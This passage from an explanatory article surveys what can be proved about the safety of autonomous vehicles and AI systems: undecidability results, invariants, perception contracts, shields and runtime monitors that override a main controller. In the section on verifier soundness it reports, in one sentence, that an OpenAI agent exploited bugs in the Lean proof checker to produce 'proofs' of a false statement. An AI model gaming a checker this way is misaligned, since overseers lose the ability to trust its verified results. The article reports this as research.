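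Some methods instead adjust the bounds during operation, widening them after an error and narrowing them after a run of successes. This can keep long-run coverage close to its target even as conditions change, but coverage can still fall below the target for a while. The car must also learn the true answer soon after each prediction. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check the prediction a second later, but if it never detects the pedestrian, it may not find out that it made an error.

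## Does undecidability rule out proving one particular system safe?

The warnings and error bounds in the previous section concern perception. The planner, controller and emergency-stop logic are often ordinary software, which engineers might hope to prove safe outright. But several recent papers use the halting problem and related results to argue that nobody can fully certify advanced AI systems.

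### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a verifier could always decide whether a controller ever outputs a speed above 50 km/h. To find out whether some program M halts, we could write a controller that runs M, ignores the result and then outputs 200 km/h. This controller breaks the limit exactly when M halts, because it outputs nothing while M is running. The verifier's answer would reveal whether M halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

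The same construction works for any other property. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, the new controller runs M and then behaves like a program that has it. If the silent program has the property, the controller runs M and then behaves like a program that lacks it.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. It also doesn't directly cover collisions, which happen while a program runs and are not part of its output. Kang and Kim (2026) therefore prove the result for such events separately in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. They assume that running M first neither causes the harmful event nor prevents it later, which is why the car in the first section stayed parked until the program finished.

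Unsafe programs are easier to identify than safe ones. Anyone can confirm that an unsafe program is unsafe by running it until the harm occurs, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that some requirements are even harder to check. If a program must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm every case of compliance or every violation.

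### When simple software controls continuous motion

These proofs use programs with unlimited memory, whereas emergency-braking logic might need only a few bits. But a simple program can be just as hard to analyse when it controls physical quantities.

A hybrid automaton is a model that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching. It has a finite number of modes, such as "cruise" and "brake", and real-valued variables, such as distance and speed. Each mode has rules for how the variables change and conditions for switching to another mode, and a switch can reset some of the variables. Checking safety usually means asking whether any run can reach an error state, as *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) explains. This is called the reachability problem.

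Reachability is undecidable even for linear hybrid automata. Kamireddy (2018) notes in *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* that the proof uses two-counter machines, simple computers that also appear in the undecidability proof for POMDPs.

A continuous quantity, such as the water level in a tank, can act as a counter. A level of 2⁻ⁿ metres stands for the number n, so a level of exactly 1 metre means zero. To add one, the automaton drains the tank and fills an empty one at half the rate. When the first tank is empty, the level in the second is half the first tank's starting level, or 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ metres. To subtract one, the automaton fills the second tank at twice the drain rate instead. Four tanks are enough for two counters, and a finite set of modes can represent a two-counter machine's program. If we label the mode for "halt" as an error, deciding whether the automaton can reach an error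 means deciding whether the machine halts.

No real tank could do this for long. At n = 100 the water would be about 10⁻³⁰ metres deep, far less than the width of an atom. But a verifier works with the model, which allows exact levels.

Researchers have worked out which restrictions make reachability decidable. The table combines results from *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013), *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) and *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012).

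| Class of model | Restrictions | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | Every variable is a clock, and all clocks run at the same rate | Yes (PSPACE-complete) |
| Timed automata with a stopwatch | As above, but one clock can pause | No |
| Initialised rectangular automata | Each variable's rate stays within fixed limits in each mode, the variable resets whenever those limits change, and the model never compares variables that change differently | Yes |
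| Rectangular automata, limited time | No resets required, but no rate is negative | Yes (NEXPTIME-complete) |
| Rectangular automata, limited time | No resets required, and rates can be positive or negative | No |

The reset rule prevents the trick with the tanks, because a tank that switches from filling to draining must reset its level, which erases the number it stores.

The rule also excludes most models of cars, because when a car starts to brake, its acceleration changes but its speed doesn't reset. Yet *Slow Down, Move Over* used a theorem prover to prove that a hybrid model of cars in a lane is safe, even though no algorithm can decide safety for all hybrid models.

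### Every algorithm fails somewhere

Undecidability means that for every algorithm, there is some system on which it gives a wrong answer or none. But no single system makes every algorithm fail, because one program always prints "safe" and another always prints "unsafe", and for any given car, one of them is right. To find out which, we need a proof or a counterexample. The undecidability of planning in POMDPs is likewise a result about an infinite set of problems.

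Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound verifier will never certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety from that verifier, and does something harmful if it finds one. If the verifier certified the program, the program would cause harm and the certificate would be wrong. A sound verifier therefore never certifies it, so the program keeps searching and does no harm. But this argument proves that the program is safe, provided the verifier is sound, and a different verifier could accept this proof.

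Programs like this are probably rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs. Of those he could classify, about 1.6% were unsafe, and every unsafe one did the forbidden thing within 128 steps. This is more encouraging for engineers who write their own software than for anyone who has to check code from an untrusted source.

### A proof that covers infinitely many runs

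Kang and Kim explain that most safety proofs use an invariant, a property of the system's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes the harm. By induction, the property holds after any number of steps.

Consider a thermostat that controls a drone's battery heater. It reads the battery's temperature once a second, turns the heater off at 30 °C or above, and turns it on below that. The temperature rises by at most 0.5 °C a second with the heater on and doesn't rise with it off. The specification is that the battery never exceeds 31 °C.

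If the battery starts at 10 °C, "the temperature is at most 30.5 °C" is an invariant. If a reading is below 30 °C, the temperature stays below 30.5 °C for the next second. If it is between 30 and 30.5 °C, the heater turns off and the temperature doesn't rise. This argument covers every possible sequence of temperatures over an unlimited time, but it assumes that the battery doesn't warm up with the heater off. That assumption can fail if the drone is left in hot sunshine.

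Finding the right invariant can take some thought. For a car, "there has been no collision yet" is too weak, because a car 1 m from a wall at 50 km/h satisfies it and then crashes. The proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety works because it uses a stronger property, that the gap is large enough for the car to stop in time.

### Safe programs that are hard or impossible to prove safe

Some systems have no known proof of safety. In an example adapted from Pérez-Acle, a car's controller checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and drives into a wall if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The car is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a proof that the car is safe would also prove the conjecture. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

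A safety proof can become available even though the car itself hasn't changed. One could also write a controller that crashes only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody could have proved that car safe until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with the AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the proof came with 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A safety proof for the car could now build on those lines.

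Some safe programs can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms. Suppose a controller searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and crashes the car if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the car is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the car is safe, although a stronger set of axioms can.

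Thermostats and braking rules don't depend on unsolved mathematics. If an engineer found that a car's safety depended on Goldbach's conjecture, they would rewrite the controller to remove that dependence.

### Does finite memory solve the problem?

Every real computer has finite memory, so its safety is decidable in principle. An algorithm could follow the machine from state to state until it found a harmful state or had checked every reachable state. But n bits of memory have up to 2ⁿ states, which is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ for one kilobyte.

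Pérez-Acle shows that checking a program can take about as long as running it. For any verifier that always correctly decides whether a program does something forbidden within its first T steps, some short program forces the verifier to work for roughly T steps. That program runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so any faster verdict would be wrong. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved that checking the safety of AI agents with bounded context, stored values and running time is decidable but PSPACE-complete.

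These are worst cases, as with motion planning. The thermostat's proof is equally short whether its computer has a kilobyte of memory or a gigabyte, because a proof that uses an invariant doesn't have to list the computer's states.

### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that some safe decisions by autonomous systems contain too much information for any fixed verifier to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, unlike a million zeros, which a short program can print.

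Hasan encodes each decision as a string x that contains the system's input, its output and a safety policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that, for any sound verifier and all large enough n, the verifier can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

To see why, suppose the verifier could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search through the verifier's proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement for a given n, and print the x in it. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the search, plus roughly log n bits to store n. For large n this total is much less than n, so a short program would print a string that the verifier had proved no short program can print.

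This proof is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. The theorem rules out only proofs that a decision is both compliant and above that complexity. The unprovable part is the claim about complexity, so the argument would work equally well if P(x) meant "x is a string".

Suppose the policy limits the commanded speed to 50 km/h. The input might be a camera image with millions of unpredictable pixel values, so K(x) could be enormous. A verifier can still certify every compliant x by comparing the commanded speed with 50, which contradicts Hasan's conclusion. The same holds for any policy that a program can check for a single decision, such as requiring a planned trajectory to stay at least 1 m from every detected object. If the output were a program that could run forever, some compliant cases might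 have no proof, but that would follow from the work of Turing and Gödel and would have little to do with the camera image's complexity.

Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each decision, which is a sensible way to build a system. But if the conclusion were right, some compliant decisions would have no such proof for the verifier to check.

### Systems that halt and systems that change

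In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether any given AI system is aligned. They propose building systems from parts and operations with proven properties, and making each system halt after a limited number of steps. If inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a computer could in principle run such a system on all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output, though Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this may take far too long.

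Halting on every input isn't enough to make safety decidable if the inputs can be any length. For example, a controller could take a number n, run some program M for n steps, and command 200 km/h if M has finished by then. This controller always halts, but it is safe for all n if and only if M never halts. Halting isn't necessary for a proof either, since the thermostat runs forever and can still be proved safe.

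Melo and colleagues also suggest a faster method that skips the exhaustive check. A second program tests each output and replaces any that fails with a default output that passes. This guarantees that every output passes the test, however badly the original system behaves. For a car in an inevitable collision state, though, no acceptable default exists. The test also depends on perception, so a trajectory through a pedestrian whom the cameras missed may pass.

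Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting the question to finite, halting systems shifts the difficulty without removing it. He concedes that safety is decidable for one fixed finite structure, though the check can be intractable. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures, and he concludes that none can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. A manufacturer can avoid this limit by certifying only the hardware it sells.

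Gumbau Mezquita's more interesting argument is about systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its modified successor. He proves that if Φ makes some safe programs unsafe, and certain further conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program is safe exactly if its successor is safe". He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

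The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because one particular sequence of programs may still have a simple safety proof. Suppose a delivery robot rewrites its software every night so that its top speed alternates between 20 and 30 km/h. The software never stops changing, but the robot never exceeds 30 km/h, whatever Φ would do to other programs.

A more useful robot could install a new planner only if it came with a proof that it preserves a fixed invariant. The robot could keep improving indefinitely, although it would have to reject good updates for which nobody had found a proof. Whoever writes the update would have to find the proof, and the robot would only have to check it, which a program much simpler than a general AI can do. This answers Gumbau Mezquita's objection that any supervisor capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so just as hard to certify.

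### Designing a system so that a proof exists

Since no verifier can approve every safe system, engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify and reject the rest. Kang and Kim recommend building a system so that it is proved safe before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. The guaranteed safe AI programme has a similar aim.

Suppose a planner searches until it finds a trajectory. It almost always finishes within 50 milliseconds, but nobody can prove that it always will. An engineer could replace it with a planner that makes at most 1,000 attempts, each taking at most 0.05 milliseconds, and, if none succeeds, brakes along a path that the car has already checked. The search then provably takes at most 50 milliseconds, but the car will sometimes brake when a slightly longer search would have found a way round the obstacle.

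Operating systems already use this approach. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires the programmer to supply the proof, and the recipient only checks it.

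How many safe designs this excludes depends on the method. Pérez-Acle examined every model with three, four or five states in a simple class. A crude rule rejected any model containing the forbidden action, even if the model could never perform it. This rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. In a separate test on 483,641 very short programs, more careful methods correctly settled 98.2% of the cases. Even a method that rejects most safe designs can be enough for a manufacturer if it accepts one useful design.

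The wording of a requirement can also help. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a system meets by visibly doing something, such as a car testing its brakes before it moves off. A finite record can confirm the test, and nothing the car does later can undo it. But "never collides" can't be rephrased this way, so it still needs an invariant, a restricted design or a runtime monitor. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes safety bounds that physical mechanisms enforce whatever the software does. For example, if a warehouse robot's gearing keeps it below 2 m/s, a proof about its speed doesn't need to include its planner.

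Kang and Kim list four conditions on which any such proof depends. The verifier must be sound, the axioms must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the model must match the deployed system. Even widely trusted verifiers can be unsound. Two recent updates to Lean fixed errors that could have let it accept invalid proofs, and an OpenAI agent had used one of these errors to produce two separate "proofs" of a false statement. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking each proof with a second, independent program. But a second checker can't detect a mismatch between the model and the deployed system, because both programs would be checking a proof about the same model.

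## What has been proved about systems with learned perception?

A safety proof for a car that uses a neural network for perception needs some statement about the network's output. Nobody can mathematically describe every image that shows a pedestrian, so some researchers have tried to use weaker statements, such as a limit on the error in the network's distance estimates, to prove that the whole vehicle is safe. Others prove nothing about the network and add a simpler component that can override it.

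### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated bound on perception error that is tight enough for engineers to prove the rest of the system safe. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, introduced the idea with his colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares it to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the reading is never off by more than 5 miles an hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

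Suppose a network estimates a car's offset from the centre of its lane. At each step, the car moves back towards the centre by half the estimated offset, while wind and bumps push it up to 0.2 m either way. The car is safe as long as its true offset is at most 0.9 m.

Engineers begin by collecting images for which they know the true offset. If the network's error never exceeds 0.4 m, they can adopt that figure as the contract. They then prove that the controller copes with every error the contract allows. If the true offset is x, the error v and the push w, the next offset is

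x − (x + v)/2 + w = x/2 − v/2 + w.

If the car starts within 0.9 m of the centre, its distance from the centre after one step is at most 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.85 m, so it stays within 0.9 m at every later step. Finally, the engineers check on fresh images how often the error stays below 0.4 m.

A contract can depend on where the car is. At the centre of the lane, this controller tolerates an error of up to 1.4 m in either direction. When the car is 0.9 m to the right of centre, overestimating the offset by up to 2.3 m does no harm, but underestimating it by more than 0.5 m could send the car out of its lane.

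*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) states the two conditions formally. Let R be a set of safe states, and let M(x) be the set of estimates that the contract allows when the true state is x.

- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and every environment the contract covers, perception produces an estimate in M(x).
- **Correctness:** from every state x in R, every estimate in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the system in R.

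If both conditions hold, the system is guaranteed to stay safe indefinitely. Engineers can prove correctness, which is a mathematical statement about the controller and the vehicle. Conformance concerns the network and the world, and so far researchers have mostly checked it by testing. For example, a lane-keeping study by Mitra's group established correctness through program analysis but relied on data for evidence of conformance.

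Mitra's group has proved the safety of lane-tracking systems for cars and landing systems for aircraft, according to Quanta Magazine. Mitra said the assurance that a network meets its bounds is statistical. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the approach by landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft that year.

Boeing's Dragos Margineantu divided landing into two tasks, aligning the aircraft with the runway and making sure the runway is clear. Alignment suits a contract well because engineers can measure it with a few numbers. But a bound on position error does not guarantee that the network will report a vehicle on the runway.

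Even a small failure rate matters when perception runs continuously. Suppose 996 out of 1,000 new images conform to the lane-keeping contract. At ten images a second, the error would exceed the bound about once every 25 seconds. Most of these errors would probably be harmless, since the car usually has room to spare, but the proof no longer rules out the car leaving its lane.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

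A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state, but a moving car has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract by computing the set of true states that could have produced each estimate. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. If the network estimates that another car is 30 m ahead and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 36 m, the controller uses 22 m.

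They proved that this keeps the system safe if perception meets the contract and if states can be ranked by risk, so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Distances to the car ahead can be ranked this way, because braking hard enough for a gap of 22 m is also enough for 36 m. Ranking is harder for steering. If the car might be 0.8 m left of centre or 0.7 m right of it, a sharp right turn helps in the first case and makes the second worse.

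Miao and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used real networks to detect vehicles and lanes. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish these than with perfect perception.

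The theorem rules out failures when its assumptions hold, so the 12 remaining failures came from a broken assumption. Miao and colleagues trained a second network on about three hours of simulated driving to predict the set of possible states. On test data, this set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, and they traced all 12 failures to cases where the set missed it. The correction's success also depended heavily on the controller. With one steering method it made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe, but with another it made only six safe.

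### Error bounds for a whole run

Conformal prediction can replace an assumed error bound with one that holds with a stated probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound the error over an entire run. The method treats each recorded run as a single case and takes the largest error in it, so the bound holds even though neighbouring frames resemble each other.

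Perception is often much worse in some places than in others, so a single error bound for all situations would be needlessly loose where perception is good. Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and calculate a separate bound for each. To keep the total chance of an excessive error below 5%, they split the 5% among the regions, so three regions could get 1%, 1% and 3%. An optimisation program chooses the region boundaries and the shares.

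For each step, a second program then calculates a set containing every state the vehicle could have reached if all errors stay within their bounds. If none of these sets touches a wall, the vehicle avoids the walls with a probability of at least 95%. The sets may be larger than necessary but never too small, so the method is sound but incomplete. It covers a fixed number of steps, which avoids the undecidable questions about what a system can ever reach.

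One of their two test systems was a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner and a neural network. They proved that over 50 steps, or five seconds, the car stays about 21 cm from the walls with 95% probability. The best result with an older method, which varies the error bound with time instead of position, was 20 cm. The gain was larger for the other system, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Its sets of reachable states over 90 steps were about 21% smaller in total than with the older method.

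The proof for the racing car took around 200 hours of computing, mostly because the car always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the calculated set includes some states where the car would steer left and others where it would steer right, the program has to follow both possibilities, so the number of branches grows rapidly. Geng and colleagues limit this growth by merging similar branches into one larger set, which is faster but less precise.

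| Most branches allowed per step | Computing time | Proved distance from the walls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 hours | 9.0 cm |
| 50 | 74 hours | 19.9 cm |
| 100 | 109 hours | 21.0 cm |
| 300 | 213 hours | 21.0 cm |

With a 95% guarantee for one corner, the car could still hit a wall on one corner in 20. The strongest assumption is that future runs resemble the recorded ones, with the same controller, the same corner and similar starting positions. The proof also assumes that the tyres never slip. Geng and colleagues report no runs on a physical car.

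### Moving to a new environment

A contract tested in California may fail in Norway, so *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second probability to the guarantee, the probability that the model still describes perception in the new place.

One method divides the possible states into tiles and records how often perception makes each kind of error in each tile. If 20 of 200 estimates in one tile are too high, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 15%, so the model includes that whole range. A program called a model checker then calculates the system's lowest probability of success across all error rates in these ranges. In a new environment, engineers collect more data and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the new error rates still fall within the original ranges. The full guarantee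 is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β.

Wider ranges are more likely to cover the new environment, but they also allow for worse perception, which lowers the probability of success that the model checker can guarantee.

In one simulated test, a vehicle had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. From the usual starting point, Peper and colleagues proved a success probability of at least 69%. Much of the shortfall from 100% comes from the model's coarseness. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the tiles raised the proved probability for the same vehicle from 3.6% to 99.98%.

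Peper and colleagues then shifted the perception errors to imitate new environments. The reported confidence in the model was between 65% and 78% for four data sets from the original environment, and zero for ten shifted environments. However, all ten shifts were large, and the vehicle's actual success rate had fallen to about half or lower. They left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the model still covered those.

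The confidence figures are also optimistic, because Peper and colleagues calculate a confidence for each tile and report the median, which can be high even if the model is wrong in almost half of the tiles. A vehicle that spends most of its time in those tiles would get little protection. The researchers chose the median because the lowest value is unhelpfully low when some tiles have little data, but a guarantee for the whole system needs the ranges to hold wherever the vehicle might go.

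Their second test used a version of the valley-climbing car that estimates its position from noisy images. They proved that the car had a 99.91% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps, but the proof assumed that it started well up the slope and at full speed. Both tests were in simulation.

### Shields, and states with no permitted action

A shield is a component that removes dangerous actions from the list a policy can choose from. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The model divides distance from the line into five ranges and heading into three, giving 15 states, and the aircraft can go left, right or straight on.

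If perception were perfect, the shield would know the state. It would permit an action if, with the best possible choices afterwards, the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within the next few steps were at most λ. Because perception makes mistakes, conformal prediction instead gives the shield a set of states that contains the true state with a probability of, say, 95%. The shield permits an action only if the action meets the limit λ in every state in the set.

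Sometimes no action passes this test. Suppose the aircraft might be near either the left or the right edge of the taxiway. The shield permits only a right turn near the left edge and only a left turn near the right edge, so it permits no action when both positions are possible. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state.

Even with perfect perception, the shield can leave an aircraft with no permitted action. It looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it may permit a move into a position from which every further action is too risky. Earlier shields avoided this by always permitting at least the safest available action, but this rules out an overall guarantee because even the safest action may lead directly to an accident.

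Scarbro and colleagues proved that with perfect perception, a system that starts in a safe state and never gets stuck has a probability of failing within n steps of at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

This bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With λ = 10%, the strictest setting in the experiments, it is 41% for five steps and 96% for thirty. Lowering it to 1% for thirty steps would require a λ of about 0.03%, and a shield that strict would leave the aircraft stuck more often.

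They have not proved a similar bound for imperfect perception. One obstacle is that the shield changes the aircraft's behaviour and therefore the images its camera records. The calibration images come from a different mix of situations than the shielded aircraft meets, so the conformal guarantee may no longer hold. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating the process, but have not yet tried it.

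The results for imperfect perception are estimates. The researchers took images of a simulated taxiway from a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft, and measured how often the network reported each set of states. A model checker then calculated the chance of failing, getting stuck or succeeding over up to 30 steps. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures, but the aircraft got stuck much more often and completed fewer runs than with a shield that treated the network's output as correct. At 95% coverage, the aircraft could also complete more runs with the new shield than with the simpler one. The calculation assumes that errors at successive steps are independent once the true state is known, which would be false if the lens were dirty.

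Getting stuck is acceptable on a taxiway, where the aircraft can stop and call a human operator, but it would be much more dangerous during a landing.

### Why a monitor for a car has to see

A runtime monitor is a simpler component that checks a complex one during operation and can override it. The Boeing 777 uses this arrangement, with a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. In the general version, called the Simplex architecture, the simple controller takes over before the system leaves the set of states from which it can recover.

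This approach is attractive because engineers only need to verify the monitor. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, uses seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, to show how much work verification takes. The kernel's proof is about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years.

Chow and colleagues argue that ordinary monitors do not solve the problem for cars. In an aircraft, control is the complicated part and the monitor can rely on the instruments, but a car is most likely to fail at perception. If the car's monitor relies on the main neural network for perception, it will miss the same pedestrian as the main planner, so it needs perception of its own.

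They want a monitor to be verifiable, honest and sound. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough to check thoroughly. An honest one intervenes only when there is real danger, and a sound one prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot have all three properties, because being both honest and sound takes sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

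For example, a laser scanner receives reflections from snowflakes as well as from vehicles. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the reflections come from close by, it could miss a motorcycle that fills less of the view. If it brakes for fewer reflections, it will stop for snow on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would help, but then someone has to verify it.

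Automatic emergency braking in current cars is useful but not sound, because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety using the car's full perception system can be honest and sound, but nobody can verify that system.

Chow and colleagues use the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The main system must give the monitor a certificate with each proposed action. To drive straight on, it submits laser readings that show a clear path. Each reading is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam before the point that reflected it. The monitor checks that all these points lie beyond the car's stopping distance, that they cover the full width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small.

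The main system can use software of any complexity to leave out reflections from snowflakes, so the monitor doesn't need to recognize snow. The main system can't invent readings, because the sensor signs each one cryptographically. If it wrongly leaves out the readings from a motorcycle, the certificate will have a motorcycle-sized gap, and the monitor will reject it.

The developers built the system on a one-tenth-scale car with a real laser scanner, using confetti as snow and coloured tape as lane markings. It is one of the few designs here that have been run on hardware by their developers, but a demonstration on a small car does not prove that the system would work on a full-sized one. The argument also depends on trustworthy sensors and brakes, and someone could still step into the path a moment after it was clear.

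Certificates for lanes are less convincing than those for obstacles, because a lane marking lacks the clear physical meaning of an unobstructed laser beam. The main system supplies a camera image and the lines it has identified as lane markings. One version also uses laser readings to check that the lines lie on the ground, but a crack or an old marking would pass that check too.

### Perception Simplex

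In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the monitor its own perception but simplify its task enough to analyse it. They looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the automated system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her. To avoid such crashes, a car has to detect the obstacle and determine its distance, but doesn't have to classify it.

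The monitor uses an existing program that separates the ground from obstacles in laser data. The scanner sends out a vertical stack of beams. For each pair of neighbouring beams, the program calculates the slope of the line between the two points they hit. The slope is 0° on flat ground and 90° on a vertical surface. If it changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the program registers an obstacle.

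Bansal and colleagues proved when this works. Suppose at least two beams hit an upright obstacle on flat ground. The slope starts at 0° on the ground, takes some value between the last ground point and the first point on the obstacle, and reaches 90° between the two points on the obstacle. It rises 90° in two changes, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. If an obstacle is so low that only one beam hits it, the proof needs an extra condition. Because beams spread out with distance, the minimum height that the program is certain to detect depends on the range. They extended the analysis to sloping ground, raised obstacles and small measurement errors.

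This gives the car a speed limit. If regulators require the car to detect everything above a certain height, the analysis gives the range at which detection is certain, and the stopping-distance formula converts that range into a maximum speed. For obstacles at least 0.75 m tall and a simulated scanner with 32 beams, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. Below that speed, the monitor always brakes in time for a stationary obstacle that the main system has missed.

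The calculation assumes a computing delay of at most 0.01 seconds. In their measurements, the monitor's steps took about 0.008 seconds on average, but the steps' worst times add up to about 0.048 seconds. Using the worst-case total would lower the speed limit slightly, to about 63 km/h. Fog would lower it much more. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the scanner's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. If the scanner's range falls from 100 m to 10 m, the same formula allows about 44 km/h, and at 1 m it allows 13 km/h.

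In 2,400 simulated approaches to a stopped vehicle, a system whose main perception had missed the vehicle had the same outcomes below the speed limit as one that braked from the start. Above the limit, the system that had missed the vehicle had more collisions.

They also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by real Waymo cars. By their automatic criteria, it detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. They examined the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the program had split into several pieces, and concluded that the detector had missed nothing. This is encouraging, but the same vehicles appear in many consecutive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

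The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic and has no time limit, but it covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Its strongest assumption is that every beam that hits a solid object within range returns a signal, which can fail for very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The full program then groups points and filters out noise, and nobody has proved that these steps never discard a real obstacle.

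In Chow and colleagues' terms, Perception Simplex is partly verifiable and gives up some of the other two properties. It sometimes brakes for obstacles that are not there, and its guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road. It also guards only against the main system failing to detect an obstacle. If a deer jumps out and the main system detects it, the monitor withdraws, even if the main system then hits the deer, because the monitor cannot determine whether swerving would cause a worse crash.

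### When the car stops seeing

A car may also lose its observations altogether, for example if a sensor fails. An eyes-closed safety kernel is the set of states from which a vehicle can stay safe even if it gets no further information about another road user. From each of these states, at least one plan keeps the vehicle safe whatever the other road user does within stated limits.

This is more demanding than staying out of inevitable collision states. A robot with working sensors might pass a person in a corridor on whichever side they leave free, but a blind robot has to choose a side in advance, and the person may step the same way. A position may therefore be safe with working sensors but lie outside the kernel.

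The warehouse robot from earlier only has to be at rest when anyone touches it. It is in the kernel whenever nobody is within 3.2 m, the distance at which it must start to respond. If it slows down before anyone gets closer than that, a sudden loss of its sensors never causes a collision while it is moving. The guarantee is certain within the model and lasts as long as the robot stays parked, but it requires the robot to keep larger distances even while its sensors work.

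The robot must also notice the loss, and if that takes an extra half second, the distance grows from 3.2 m to about 5 m. It is easy to detect that a camera has stopped sending images, but not that a network has reported an empty corridor when someone is standing in it. In that case the robot would have no reason to begin its emergency stop.

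## What can testing and driving records establish?

A driving record includes every crash, whatever the cause, so it doesn't rely on assumptions about the vehicle's tyres, its sensors or the people around it, as a safety proof for the whole vehicle does. But the worst crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive enormous distances without one before its record provides much evidence of safety.

### How far a fleet has to drive

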